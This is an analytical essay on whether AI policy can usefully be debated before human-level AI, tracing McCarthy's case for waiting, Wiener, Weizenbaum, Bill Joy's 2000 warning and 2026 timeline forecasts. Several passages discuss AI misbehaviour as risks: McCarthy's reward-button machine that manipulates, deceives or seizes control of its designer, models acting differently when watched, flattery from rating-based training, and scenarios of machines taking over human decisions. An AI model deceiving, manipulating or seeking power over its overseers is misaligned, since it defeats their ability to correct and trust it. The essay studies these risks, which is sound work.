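# Can AI policy be debated usefully before human-level AI is near? From McCarthy and Bill Joy to 2026

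## What the dispute is about

Since at least 1972, people who work on artificial intelligence have disagreed about when the public and governments should start to debate policy for human-level AI. Human-level AI is a system that can solve problems and achieve goals in the world as well as people can. This definition follows McCarthy (2007), *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, which describes making such programs as the field's ultimate effort. The definition concerns performance, so a program could meet it without thinking the way people do. A chess program that beats every human player but can do nothing else falls well short. McCarthy also doubted that "is this machine intelligent?" has a yes-or-no answer, since intelligence involves many mechanisms and researchers had learned to program only some of them. A machine can therefore be far better than people at one task and far worse at another,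 so any claim that AI has reached human level is partly a judgement.

John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote in 1972 that policy on the use of human-level AI could wait until people knew more about it. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, thought it was dangerous to wait. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in *Wired* magazine, Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species.

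The dispute is over whether debating AI policy can improve decisions while human-level AI is still some way off. The debate is premature if people do not yet know enough for it to help.

### Discussion, research and rules

The phrase "AI policy debate" covers three things that have little in common. Public discussion takes place in magazines, lectures and hearings, mostly among people who will never draft a law. Policy research is slower and tries to find out what systems can do, how societies have handled comparable risks, and what a given rule would cost. Binding rules are laws, treaties and licence conditions that a court or regulator can enforce.

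A good argument against one of these may be a poor argument against another. The claim that nobody understands the technology well enough to regulate it is a serious objection to a detailed statute, but it is nearly self-defeating as an objection to research, since research is how people would come to understand the technology. The complaint that lurid talk frightens the public and the people who fund science counts against some kinds of public discussion, but hardly at all against a small group studying liability law. Arguments in favor need the same caution. Even if Joy's essay got people thinking, a treaty drafted in 2000 would not necessarily have been a good one.

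An early case shows how easily people blur the distinction. Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, used archives to reconstruct a conference held in June 1972 at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como. Ten men from AI research and neighbouring industries met there to consider the social implications of their work. McCarthy, who attended, said it was too early to speculate, but the group went on to discuss loss of control over systems too complex to understand, the help that intelligent machines might give to "political megalomaniacs", and cut-throat international competition. The organiser, Donald Michie of Edinburgh University, handed out a questionnaire that asked when machines would approach adult human intelligence and whether the risk of a takeover was significant. The participants then put off any action until the technology had advanced, and signed a conclusion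 that committed them to no further work on the subject. They thought it was too early for rules, although they had spent the conference speculating about the risks.

### Four tests of usefulness

A debate's usefulness depends on whether it adds knowledge, builds institutions or skills, produces lasting rules, and avoids doing harm through error or polarisation. The accuracy of its predictions is not enough to judge it by, because a warning can come true without having helped anybody, and a debate can leave something of value even if the danger never arrives.

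A debate adds knowledge when people learn something from it that is relevant to a decision and that they would otherwise have learned later or not at all. This might be a measurement, a clearer definition, or a good reason to drop a fear. A list of dangers is a weaker result, even when it is right. Powell credits the Serbelloni group with naming risks with significant accuracy, but a legislator who received its list would still not have known which risk to deal with first.

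Institutions and skills outlast public attention. Examples include an office with a budget, trained inspectors, and a testing method that other people can use. They are often only half built. In 2026, METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, sent four researchers to spend 11 weeks inside the AI company Anthropic. Nobody could have arranged that on short notice without an organisation and people who knew how to do the work. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that the access depends on company policy, and critics doubt that METR can act as a check on a firm whose cooperation it needs.

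For this dispute, a rule lasts if officials can keep applying it to new systems as the technology changes, without rewriting its central definitions. Remaining on the statute book is a poor sign of this, since legislatures leave many obsolete laws in place.

Early debate can do harm through simple error, as when a government bans something useful or spends its effort on the wrong danger. It can also polarise people, which is slower and perhaps worse. If people take sides before there is much evidence, they may interpret later evidence as partisans, making later debate harder. But waiting does harm too, so the fair comparison is with what would have happened if nobody had raised the subject. Historians can seldom observe that alternative, so their verdicts will be rough.

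The answers can differ. A hasty law may fail within a few years but leave a competent regulator behind, and good research may go unused for decades.

### Near in time and near in knowledge

The word "near" is also ambiguous. Human-level AI may be near in time, meaning it is only a few years away, or near in knowledge, meaning researchers understand its design well enough to say how it would behave and where a safeguard would go.

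McCarthy held that a program's abilities correspond to the intellectual mechanisms its designers understand well enough to put into it. When a person outperformed a computer, or the computer needed vast amounts of calculation to keep up, he took this as proof that the designers were missing some piece of understanding. On that view, nobody could build human-level AI by accident, and there would be time to make policy between understanding how to build it and having the machine. This view also explains why he would not give a date. In 2007 he wrote that most AI researchers believed new fundamental ideas were required, and that one therefore could not predict when human-level intelligence would arrive.

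The board game Go is a small test of this picture. McCarthy wrote in the same article that Go programs were very bad players, which he blamed on a poor understanding of how humans divide a position into parts and analyse how the parts interact. Nine years later, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its engineers trained neural networks on records of human games and on games the program played against itself, and combined the networks with a search through possible moves, without first working out how humans divide a position. Developers make today's language models in a broadly similar way, by training them on data, and they cannot directly see why a trained model does what it does.

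Human-level AI could therefore arrive soon, while people are still far from understanding it. Those who want to wait for that understanding before making policy may find that the AI is built first, while those who want to legislate now have to write rules for something its own makers do not understand.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The British academic David Collingridge described the general form of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it cheaply, but they do not yet know which changes it needs. By the time its effects are clear, firms have invested in it, other technologies depend on it and people have arranged their lives around it, so changing it is slow and expensive. Writers on technology policy call this the Collingridge dilemma.

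Building a house is an everyday example. While the house is still a drawing, an architect can move the staircase in ten minutes. But the family finds out that the staircase is in the wrong place only after living there for a winter, and by then moving it means knocking down walls.

McCarthy stressed one half of Collingridge's dilemma, that people can know little early on, and Joy stressed the other, that they may be able to do little later. Collingridge advised decision-makers to expect to be wrong and to prefer technologies and policies that they could easily correct later. He did not think that better forecasting would solve the problem.

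This is sensible advice for staircases and for most technologies, but it relies on people being able to notice a mistake and correct it afterwards. The dangers that worried Joy most might not leave them that chance. The dilemma also understates how much people can learn early on. Some knowledge about a technology comes only from using it, but experiments, comparable cases and careful argument can provide some too, and a society can fund that work before the technology spreads. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about how much a society can learn this way.

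### How near human-level AI looks in late 2026

The best-known short forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose scenario *AI 2027* (2025) described a rapid run-up to superintelligence. The group's milestones differ from human-level AI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as an AI so good at coding that the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than the AI. Under the definition in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Only this last milestone resembles McCarthy's target, and it is more demanding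 in one respect, since he asked for AI that matches people, not the best experts in every field.

On 10 November 2026, every forecaster in the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027. Their estimates of the chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. Before that, Daniel Kokotajlo, then the most bullish of them, had given even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, and Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030.

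The main cause was a report that METR published on 5 November after spending weeks inside Anthropic. METR measured progress by scores on well-specified tests and estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning that changed so many forecasts.

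Even with full data the dates would be fragile. The simplest model in the August update starts from "coding uplift", the factor *u* by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies, and assumes that *u* − 1 grows exponentially. The wait for an Automated Coder is then

*T* = *d* × log₂[(*u\** − 1) / (*u* − 1)]

where *d* is the doubling time of *u* − 1 and *u\** is the uplift at which an Automated Coder exists. Kokotajlo's median guesses, as Lifland and colleagues give them, were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a final uplift of 20. The quantity has to grow nineteenfold, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and points to May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the figure they derive from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date moves up to November 2027. With a present uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as something like a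 lower bound, and his original 5 months, it slips to the spring of 2030.

The group's published forecasts have moved in much the same way. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the pace of *AI 2027*, and in November it estimated that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of that scenario. These last two figures measure different things, but a legislator who had tied a law to any of the forecast dates would have had to amend it within months.

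Other close observers are less sure. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post in his AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at not far under 50%, and would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. Ramez Naam is much more sceptical in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, and that figures from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling far shorter pieces of real research work than the forecasts imply. He finds that the length of task AI could manage at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not released equally detailed figures and is the only company METR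 studied. His evidence is a good reason to distrust inferences from test scores to real work, but it does not show that METR misjudged Anthropic.

Earlier experts were no closer to agreement. In a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, summarised by AI Impacts, about a third expected human-level intelligence to take 20 years, about a third 50 years, and the rest longer. The first group had been proved wrong by 1992. Forecasters in 2026 can measure systems that already do some of the work in question, which nobody could in 1972, but they are still extrapolating.

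Their forecasts also depend on assumptions about policy. The August figures assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and the November figures assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The 2027 date is therefore an estimate of what happens if governments and companies choose not to hold the technology back. Mowshowitz advises against both plans that need more time than 2027 allows and plans that would fail if the crucial events came later.

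## McCarthy's case for letting policy wait, 1972 to 2007

McCarthy made his case in a letter to Donald Michie, dated 21 April, before the Serbelloni conference (McCarthy, 1972). He used eleven numbered points to set out the position he planned to take there. His ninth point is that policy can wait, and it depends on several of the others.

### The letter to Michie

McCarthy began with the view that people can probably make programs more intelligent than humans in every way. He thought nobody knew how long this would take, because researchers still had to make some fundamental discoveries and had most likely not identified the fundamental problems. It might need a stroke of genius like Newton's or Einstein's, and it could take anywhere from five to five hundred years.

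He then rejected three ideas from science fiction. Robots and people would not be equal partners, because a machine as intelligent as a person would become much more intelligent with just the next generation of computers. Robots were unlikely to develop goals such as freedom or power, because somebody would have to make a deliberate effort to program anything as complex as human motivation. It would be easier and better to program computers to tell people how to achieve goals subject to constraints. Putting computers in control of decisions was unlikely to have startling effects, because people would understand the consequences of acting on a computer's advice and could devise adequate safeguards, which he did not describe. In his sixth point, he said the largest unknown was how AI would affect human motivation once people had full knowledge of the universe.

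McCarthy's seventh and eighth points are about how researchers would build such a machine. He wrote that a lot depends on whether they first understand the nature of intelligence and then program computers accordingly, which was the approach he advocated and thought most likely to succeed. The alternative was a system that improves itself without humans understanding the improvements. He wrote that this might be dangerous without precautions. For example, if a machine is programmed to make its designer press a reward button, controlling the designer may be easier than catering to his whims. But he thought the efforts of the time were too primitive to be dangerous.

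McCarthy's ninth point is that policy on human-level or better AI can wait until people know more about it. He argues that when they understand AI well enough to produce it, they will know much more about the consequences of various policies. Once they have an intelligent system, one of the first questions to ask it is what those consequences would be. Under the same point, he answers the suggestion that scientists should refrain from using AI, just as mountain climbers do not consider landing on the summit by helicopter. He replies that if science is to become a game, it should happen later rather than sooner, because humanity has too many urgent technological problems to give up any method that might help.

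McCarthy expected less from near-term AI. He thought it would resemble other advances in productivity and matter less to society than the home console and the information systems that came with it. This was a rather good forecast of the next thirty years. He closed by doubting that the conference was useful, saying the participants might just waste each other's time.

### The 1973 memorandum

A year later, McCarthy extended the argument from policy to safety engineering in *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1973). He wrote it for a meeting about government support for AI, in particular from ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. He thought people would be able to stop AI from getting out of hand if they wanted to, and that nobody would gain by producing an uncontrollable AI, even in a war. In that respect he considered it less dangerous than nuclear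 or biological technology. The main danger, in his view, was that "the bad guys" would use it successfully in some conflict.

McCarthy concluded that little could or should be done yet about keeping AI under control, because the technology for doing so should rest on a better understanding of the mechanisms of intelligence. That understanding was a long way off, and nobody could define a development program with a substantial chance of producing high intelligence by a given time. He compared the difficulty to that of designing an artificial animal in DNA that would have specified properties and breed true.

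McCarthy's reason for doing little applies to a machine that gets out of control, but not to the danger he ranked first. Keeping a weapon from an enemy depends on secrecy, alliances and treaties, and governments had used all of these with nuclear weapons without waiting for a theory of intelligence. His best defence is that in 1973 there was nothing worth keeping from anyone. His remark about uncontrollable AI is weaker, because people cause accidents even though they don't gain from them.

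### The argument as premises

McCarthy never set the argument out formally. Put together, the letter and the memorandum come to roughly this:

1. Human-level AI depends on fundamental discoveries that nobody has made and nobody can date.
2. People will become able to build it by coming to understand intelligence.
3. That understanding will show them how to make the system safe and what different policies would lead to.
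4. After the understanding arrives, enough time will remain to choose a policy and put it into force.
5. People can also ask the system itself about the policies, and can rely on its answers.
6. Holding AI back in the meantime would cost more than it saved.

So policy can wait. He did not state the fourth premise, but without it the conclusion does not follow.

McCarthy was right in 1972 that the discoveries were still to come. Other pioneers had been much bolder. Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes a 1957 talk in which Herbert Simon expected machines, in a "visible future", to handle the whole range of problems that the human mind handles. McCarthy's refusal to name a date has held up better than Simon's prediction. But it does not by itself support waiting, because we can't know that human-level AI is far away if we don't know when it will arrive.

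### Five years or five hundred

McCarthy kept the estimate for three decades. He told an interviewer that he could only say between 5 and 500 years, and added that it had taken 100 years to get from Mendel to the genetic code (McCarthy, 1987). He gave the same range in 2002 and in his slides for a public lecture at Stanford, which read "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years" (McCarthy, 2004).

The urgency implied by McCarthy's range of five to 500 years depends on how the probability is spread across it, which he never specified. If human-level AI is equally likely to arrive in any year of the range, the chance of it arriving within 20 years is about 3%. If it is equally likely to arrive in each doubling of the wait, such as from five to ten years or from ten to 20, that chance is 30%, and the odds reach even in 2022, counting from 1972. The second assumption is more natural for someone who is unsure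 even of the order of magnitude. A government that took a 30% chance seriously would have given the subject at least some attention.

Waiting is safe only if the time between clear evidence that a dangerous system is coming and its arrival is longer than the time a government needs to get from a decision to a rule in force. A stroke of genius comes without warning. Russell (2016), in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, recalls that on 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed power from the transformation of atoms as "moonshine", and that Leo Szilard invented the neutron-induced chain reaction the next day.

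The best reply on McCarthy's behalf comes from the same episode. Szilard had his idea in 1933, but nobody had a working reactor until December 1942 or a bomb until 1945. Nine years is long enough for governments to pass many laws. McCarthy could add that AI researchers had not yet identified their fundamental problems, so anyone watching the field would see them find the problems, then solve them, and only then build the machine.

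His other beliefs make this reply harder for him to use. The reactor took so long partly because it needed uranium, graphite and a large industrial effort. In his 2007 article, McCarthy thought the computers of thirty years earlier were already fast enough for human-level intelligence, if only people knew how to program them. On that view, only the program is missing, and someone who found it could run it on machines they already had. The third point of his letter shortens the time further, since the next generation of computers would then take the system well past human level.

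The strongest models turned out to need enormous data centres, which take years to build and are hard to hide, so the world has had more warning than McCarthy's beliefs implied. The reply can therefore justify delaying rules, as long as somebody watches for the signs and knows what to do when they appear. The monitoring and planning have to be done during the delay, and McCarthy proposed neither.

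### Building without understanding

McCarthy treated understanding as one of two possible routes in his seventh point, but by the ninth he was writing as if it were the only one. He seems to have thought the other route too unpromising to plan for. In 1996, in *From Here to Human-Level AI*, he described a race between two approaches that both relied on understanding. Researchers would work out either how the human intellect functions or what problems the world presents to anyone trying to achieve goals in it.

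In his 2004 slides, McCarthy wrote that if the approach through logic succeeds, people will have understood how to represent the information a machine needs. But he conceded that "a learning or evolutionary system might achieve the human-level performance without the understanding". He did not revisit his case for waiting in light of this.

McCarthy had reasons to expect little from learning programs. In the *Oral History of John McCarthy* (McCarthy and Nilsson, 2007), an interview with his Stanford colleague Nils Nilsson, he said that they mostly learned to tell one kind of thing from another, and that none would pick up a concept such as secrecy from experience. He liked a puzzle in which two people plan a birthday present for a third and must not discuss it in front of her. He wanted somebody to write down in logic all the facts needed to see why they must not. Today's language models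 answer everyday questions of this kind, although nobody wrote down the facts for them.

In 1973 McCarthy wanted safeguards to wait until the mechanisms of intelligence were understood. Capable systems have arrived before that understanding, which is the most serious problem for his argument.

A defender of McCarthy can say that people may know what a thing does without knowing how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained its mechanism in 1971. People who test language models and watch millions of others use them know far more about AI policy than anyone could have known in 1972, when there was nothing to test. On this reading, McCarthy was right that knowledge would come with the machine, and his only mistake was to expect knowledge of its mechanism. I think this defense supports much of his premise about policy, but it is weaker for safeguards.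 A clinical trial works because the drug behaves the same whether or not doctors are watching, while a machine of the reward-button type might behave differently when watched.

Another defence is that McCarthy told the field which route to take and can't be blamed for its taking a different one. But the choice of route was itself a policy question, and it could not wait, because his whole case depended on it. In the 1973 memorandum he complained that much research was misdirected, yet he expressly did not want ARPA to take a position on the scientific issues, which he thought scientists should settle in the usual way. ARPA had little wish to interfere in any case. In *An Interview with John McCarthy* (McCarthy and Aspray, 1989) he recalled that once his laboratory had the money, the agency never criticised its work or tried to influence it. Academic freedom is a good reason for such an arrangement,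 but as a result no public body ever considered which route to take. By the time learning systems had clearly won, companies had invested heavily in them and changing route had become very expensive, as Collingridge would have expected.

### The reward button

McCarthy's example of the reward button conflicts with more of his letter than he seems to have noticed. The designer wants a machine that does what he likes, and he measures its success by presses of the button. The machine could get presses by pleasing him, but also by threatening, deceiving or drugging him, and a capable enough machine would choose whichever worked best. Control over the designer would help it get presses, so it could seek power even if nobody had programmed it to. Yet four points earlier, McCarthy had argued that power-seeking robots were unlikely because creating them would take deliberate effort.

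The example also undermines the plan to ask the system for advice. If the machine's reward depends on the person asking, the most rewarding answer may not be the true one. The British mathematician I. J. Good saw this difficulty in 1965, when he wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Wikipedia's *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence*). McCarthy had the same idea but did not include this condition. Developers now use a mild version of the button when they train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and the models have tended to flatter their users.

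In McCarthy's defense, he called the approach dangerous only "without precautions and understanding", and in 1972 there was nothing to take precautions against, because no learning program could yet have manipulated anybody. People also need not take a system's advice on trust. They can ask several systems from different makers, demand reasons, and check what they can. A system that only answers questions, which is what he recommended, has fewer means of controlling people than one that acts in the world.

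These are fair points, but people would still have to decide when such efforts have stopped being primitive and develop ways to check the advice of a machine that knows more than they do. Predictions about a policy's effects over twenty years are among the hardest things to check. The machine also could not advise on whether to build it, since it would already exist, and even a perfectly honest one could only report consequences, leaving people to decide which they prefer.

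McCarthy's letter is evidence against its own conclusion. In two sentences, and with little effort, he identified a central problem of AI safety decades before anyone had a system that could exhibit it, apparently while trying to explain why there was not much to discuss. His early thinking plainly added knowledge, but it could not help anybody while it remained in a private letter.

### What restraint would cost

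McCarthy's remaining premise is that holding AI back does harm. He never made this argument in detail for AI, but he argued the general case at length on *Progress and Its Sustainability*, web pages he began in 1995. His answer to whether it is better to be safe than sorry was that progress is much more likely to be safe than stagnation. He argued that limits on progress would cause deaths through poverty and leave humanity less able to deal with emergencies. He thought many environmental, health and safety regulations had been worthwhile, but that a great many, probably most, had achieved little relative to their cost.

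This is a good argument against giving up AI research. It has hardly any force against studying the risks, which takes few resources, and only some against modest rules. It can also support acting early, because McCarthy wrote on the same page that society can survive even a large amount of irrational regulation. If so, people can survive a hasty rule on AI, and the case for waiting depends on missed dangers being survivable too. Later writers turned this into a numerical comparison of waiting and acting. Although McCarthy's slogan on these pages was that anyone who refuses to do arithmetic is doomed to talk nonsense, he did not attempt such a comparison for AI.

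### Wiener's case for thinking ahead

Twelve years before the letter, Norbert Wiener had argued for the opposite policy. Wiener was the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he rejected the belief that a machine can never go beyond what its maker puts into it. Arthur Samuel's draughts program had already learned to beat Samuel. A machine that learns can find strategies its programmers did not foresee, and because it works much faster than human thought, they may understand what it is doing only after it has done it. People would then remain in charge in theory, but their criticism would come too late to have any effect.

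Wiener argued that if people start a machine they cannot interrupt in time, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want. He imagined a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may win by those rules and destroy everything the war was meant to protect. He concluded that scientists had to imagine in advance where the new techniques might lead.

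The two men disagreed mainly about which machine people would build. McCarthy expected one that its designers would understand first, so that policy could follow. Wiener was thinking of machines that learn, which their designers come to understand late. The machines of 2026 are closer to Wiener's. McCarthy's eighth point almost summarises Wiener's worry, although McCarthy applied it only to an approach he did not favour.

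Still, Wiener did not show that a legislature could have done anything useful in 1960. He offered no rule, and an official could not tell from "be sure of the purpose" what to require or forbid. But people could have started immediately on the research question he raised, which was how to specify a purpose so that a machine following it literally does no harm.

McCarthy and Wiener, who died in 1964, never debated the question, partly because of McCarthy. SysCoI's *John McCarthy and the ‘AI’ schism from ‘cybernetics’* (2024) reproduces a passage from a book review in which McCarthy explained why he had invented the term "artificial intelligence". One reason was to escape association with cybernetics, whose concentration on analog feedback he thought misguided. He also wanted to avoid having either to accept Wiener as a guru or to argue with him.

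### The quarrel with Weizenbaum

McCarthy did argue with Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, and the result was not encouraging. Weizenbaum had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and he was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he argued that people should not give some tasks to computers, whether or not computers can do them.

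McCarthy wrote a hostile review of the book. In April 1976, Weizenbaum (1976) replied that McCarthy had misread it. McCarthy's list of its main points began with the claim that computers cannot reason as powerfully as humans. Weizenbaum answered that his main point, so far as there was one, was that no single way of seeing the world is sufficient, whether it comes from computing, science, religion or politics. He was angrier about a warning to outsiders that a struggle over appointments and tenure at MIT lay behind the book, a tactic he called "simply indecent".

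Others in the field saw merit on both sides. A correspondent at MIT's AI laboratory, who signed himself BEN (1976), told McCarthy that his review was well done and to the point. In the enclosed *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*, BEN wrote that harsh and sometimes shrill accusations against AI researchers had obscured some important concerns. McCarthy and Weizenbaum did not come to see merit in both positions. In *Reply to Weizenbaum* (McCarthy, 1986), McCarthy first corrected a spelling, then remarked that he had already commented on these views at more than sufficient length, and queried Weizenbaum's quotation marks around the words "scientific" and "technical".

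Weizenbaum had asked whether a court or a clinic should hand certain decisions to a machine, and the case for waiting leaves that question open. It applied to existing programs as much as future ones, and people had already reacted strongly to ELIZA, a very simple program. McCarthy could have replied that the answer depends on consequences, such as whether patients get better, and that nobody had measured them yet. That disagreement would have been useful, because people could have taken the measurements. Instead, both men spent much of their effort on motives and misreadings. Their exchange is a small example of early debate hardening opinions without adding much knowledge, although their rudeness probably contributed more to this than the timing did.

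### Later statements, 2002 to 2007

McCarthy returned to the future of AI in March 2002, when the website Edge published an essay by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected accelerating progress to lead to a "singularity". In his response, in *The Singularity* (Sawyer and McCarthy, 2002), McCarthy agreed that people will develop human-level AI and that it will revolutionise society, in more complicated ways than anyone had worked out. But he objected to the date, saying it might take five years or 500, though he now doubted it would take 500.

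He also denied that progress was speeding up. He thought it had changed people's lives faster in the nineteenth century than in the twentieth. At the start of the nineteenth century, crossing from the American states to the Pacific took an expedition, and by 1869 there was a railway. McCarthy (1979), in *The Real Computer Revolution*, had already told an audience that technology was changing daily life more slowly than it once had, and that the computer revolution was still to come.

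Steady progress would be a reason to wait, because it gives people time to see what is coming. But McCarthy expected progress to be steady only up to a point. In the 2007 article, he said he thought an AI system could raise itself to higher and higher intelligence by thinking about AI, but that AI had not yet reached the level at which this could begin. He and Kurzweil therefore disagreed less than they seemed to about what might follow human-level AI, which is the period in which slow policy would do the most harm.

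McCarthy's view of the science hardly changed between the letter and the 2007 article, and he did not revisit the claim about policy in the lectures and interviews of his last decade. He came closest to discussing public alarm in 1989, when he told William Aspray that IBM had purged its AI research in 1959 and officially did none until 1983, allegedly in part because the idea of machines as smart as people was bad for its image. He called those responsible villains. The story shows he knew that fear of AI could stop research, but the fear he described was IBM's worry about its customers.

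No first-hand comment by McCarthy on Bill Joy's essay is known. In 2002 he criticised Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler, all of whom Joy had discussed two years earlier, but he did not mention Joy. In the 2007 article he named the philosophers John Searle and Hubert Dreyfus, and Weizenbaum, as people who thought AI was a bad idea, but not Joy. The 2004 slides and the interview with Nilsson contain nothing about Joy or about whether the public is able to debate AI. His views on both are unknown.

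## Bill Joy's warning of April 2000

Joy argued against waiting in a *Wired* cover story that went on sale on 13 March 2000. Markoff (2000), reporting on it that day, called him an unlikely prophet because the computer industry was usually so optimistic about itself. Joy had led the design of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and worked on the Java language and three microprocessor designs. He does not mention McCarthy, who made his case for waiting in a private letter, but he contradicts him on several points.

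### The conversation in the bar and the Unabomber's passage

Joy dates his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he was sitting in a hotel bar with the philosopher John Searle at a technology conference. Ray Kurzweil joined them and resumed an argument with Searle from an earlier panel. Kurzweil said that technology would improve faster and faster and that people would become robots or merge with them. Searle said this could not happen, because robots could not be conscious. Joy had always thought of such robots as science fiction, and it shook him to hear an inventor he respected describe them as a near-term possibility. Even if Searle was right, his objection would have been little comfort, because a machine can take over someone's work without being conscious.

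Kurzweil gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. One passage describes two possible outcomes if computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people. In the first, the machines make their own decisions. People let them decide more and more because the results are better, though nobody hands over power and no machine seizes it. Eventually the decisions become too complex for people to make, and switching the machines off would be suicide. In the second, a tiny elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs anyone else's labour. That elite might kill everyone else if it were ruthless, and would keep them like domestic animals if it were kind.

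The author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people over 17 years and gravely injured a friend of Joy's, the computer scientist David Gelernter. Kurzweil's readers learn this only when they turn the page. Joy used to show the passage to friends and watch them find out, and his essay also names Kaczynski only after quoting him. Joy calls Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but says that calling him a Luddite does not answer the argument. Joy is right, though delaying the name had a drawback. In *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, an interview with Reiss (2003), he wished that people reading the essay on the web could tell more easily when he was quoting the Unabomber.

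The first outcome conflicts with McCarthy's belief that people would understand the consequences of following a computer's advice. In Kaczynski's passage, people gradually lose that understanding by relying on the advice. After ten years of letting a program schedule its operations, a hospital would probably have few staff who could do the scheduling by hand, even if the program had never made a mistake.

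Joy found a second route to the same outcome in *Robot*, a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec wrote that species almost never survive meeting superior competitors, citing South America's marsupials, which northern mammals displaced after the Isthmus of Panama rose. He argued that in a completely free market, robot industries would compete with each other for matter, energy and space, and would drive prices beyond what humans could pay. Moravec thought taxes and other government coercion could support people for a long while, but he expected robots to succeed humanity eventually. When Joy took these worries to Danny Hillis, a computer designer he admired, Hillis said the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. This did not reassure Joy, since people might also get used to the dependence Kaczynski described.

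### Self-replication

Joy's central claim is that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics differ from twentieth-century weapons because they need neither rare materials nor large facilities and can produce things that copy themselves. A bomb explodes only once, but something that doubles every day grows from one copy to more than a billion in a month, so the harm does not depend on how much anyone set out to make. Joy calls the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" because he expects knowledge alone to be enough to cause it.

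Joy feared that somebody would use genetic engineering to create a new plague, in a war, by accident or as terrorism. His fears about nanotechnology drew on Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, which imagined "assemblers" that could build almost anything atom by atom. Drexler also warned that tough artificial bacteria might spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days, a danger known as "gray goo". Joy had talked about the ethics of nanotechnology at a conference in 1989, but stopped worrying when physicists convinced him that it might not work. He started worrying again in the summer of 1999, when another physicist told him that electronics made of single molecules was now practical. He thought the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within 20 years, but nobody had built one by 2020.

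Joy qualified some of this in his conversation with Walker, *An Interview with Bill Joy*. He acknowledged that biologists still needed laboratory experiments, but expected the barrier to entry to fall as more of their work moved onto computers. He was also less afraid of a megalomaniac than of a normal business venture that ends in a disaster nobody foresaw. Police can look for terrorists but have no reason to investigate a company that is doing nothing wrong.

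Joy's two differences hold only partly for AI. The strongest models need enormous data centres to train, so they resemble the bomb more than he expected. But anyone who has a finished model's files can copy them in minutes. Joy worried about robots that would build more robots, which no robot in 2026 can do. He set aside software that copies itself because he thought it could at worst disable a machine or take down a network, but the most capable AI in 2026 is software.

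### Computing power to 2030

Until 1999, Joy expected Moore's law, the steady doubling of what a chip can do, to reach physical limits around 2010. The news about molecular electronics persuaded him that it could continue for another 30 years. By 2030, he wrote, people would probably be able to mass-produce machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. A million is about 20 doublings, so he was assuming one doubling every 18 months.

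The projection has held up fairly well. A desktop processor of 2000, such as Intel's one-gigahertz Pentium III, could do at most about four billion basic arithmetic operations a second. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers that went on sale in January 2025, does about 100 trillion, or some 25,000 times as many. At Joy's rate, the increase would have been roughly 90,000 times. Being off by a factor of three or four is a small error for a 25-year forecast, and the card is faster still at the less precise arithmetic that AI programs often use.

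But Joy was wrong about how it would happen. Molecular electronics did not replace silicon, and engineers got most of the gain by running thousands of small processors at once. Programs that must run one step at a time have gained far less. Joy soon became less confident. By the end of 2003 he told Reiss that conventional silicon would give another hundredfold improvement, or perhaps a thousandfold with better algorithms, and that Moore's law might fail around 2014.

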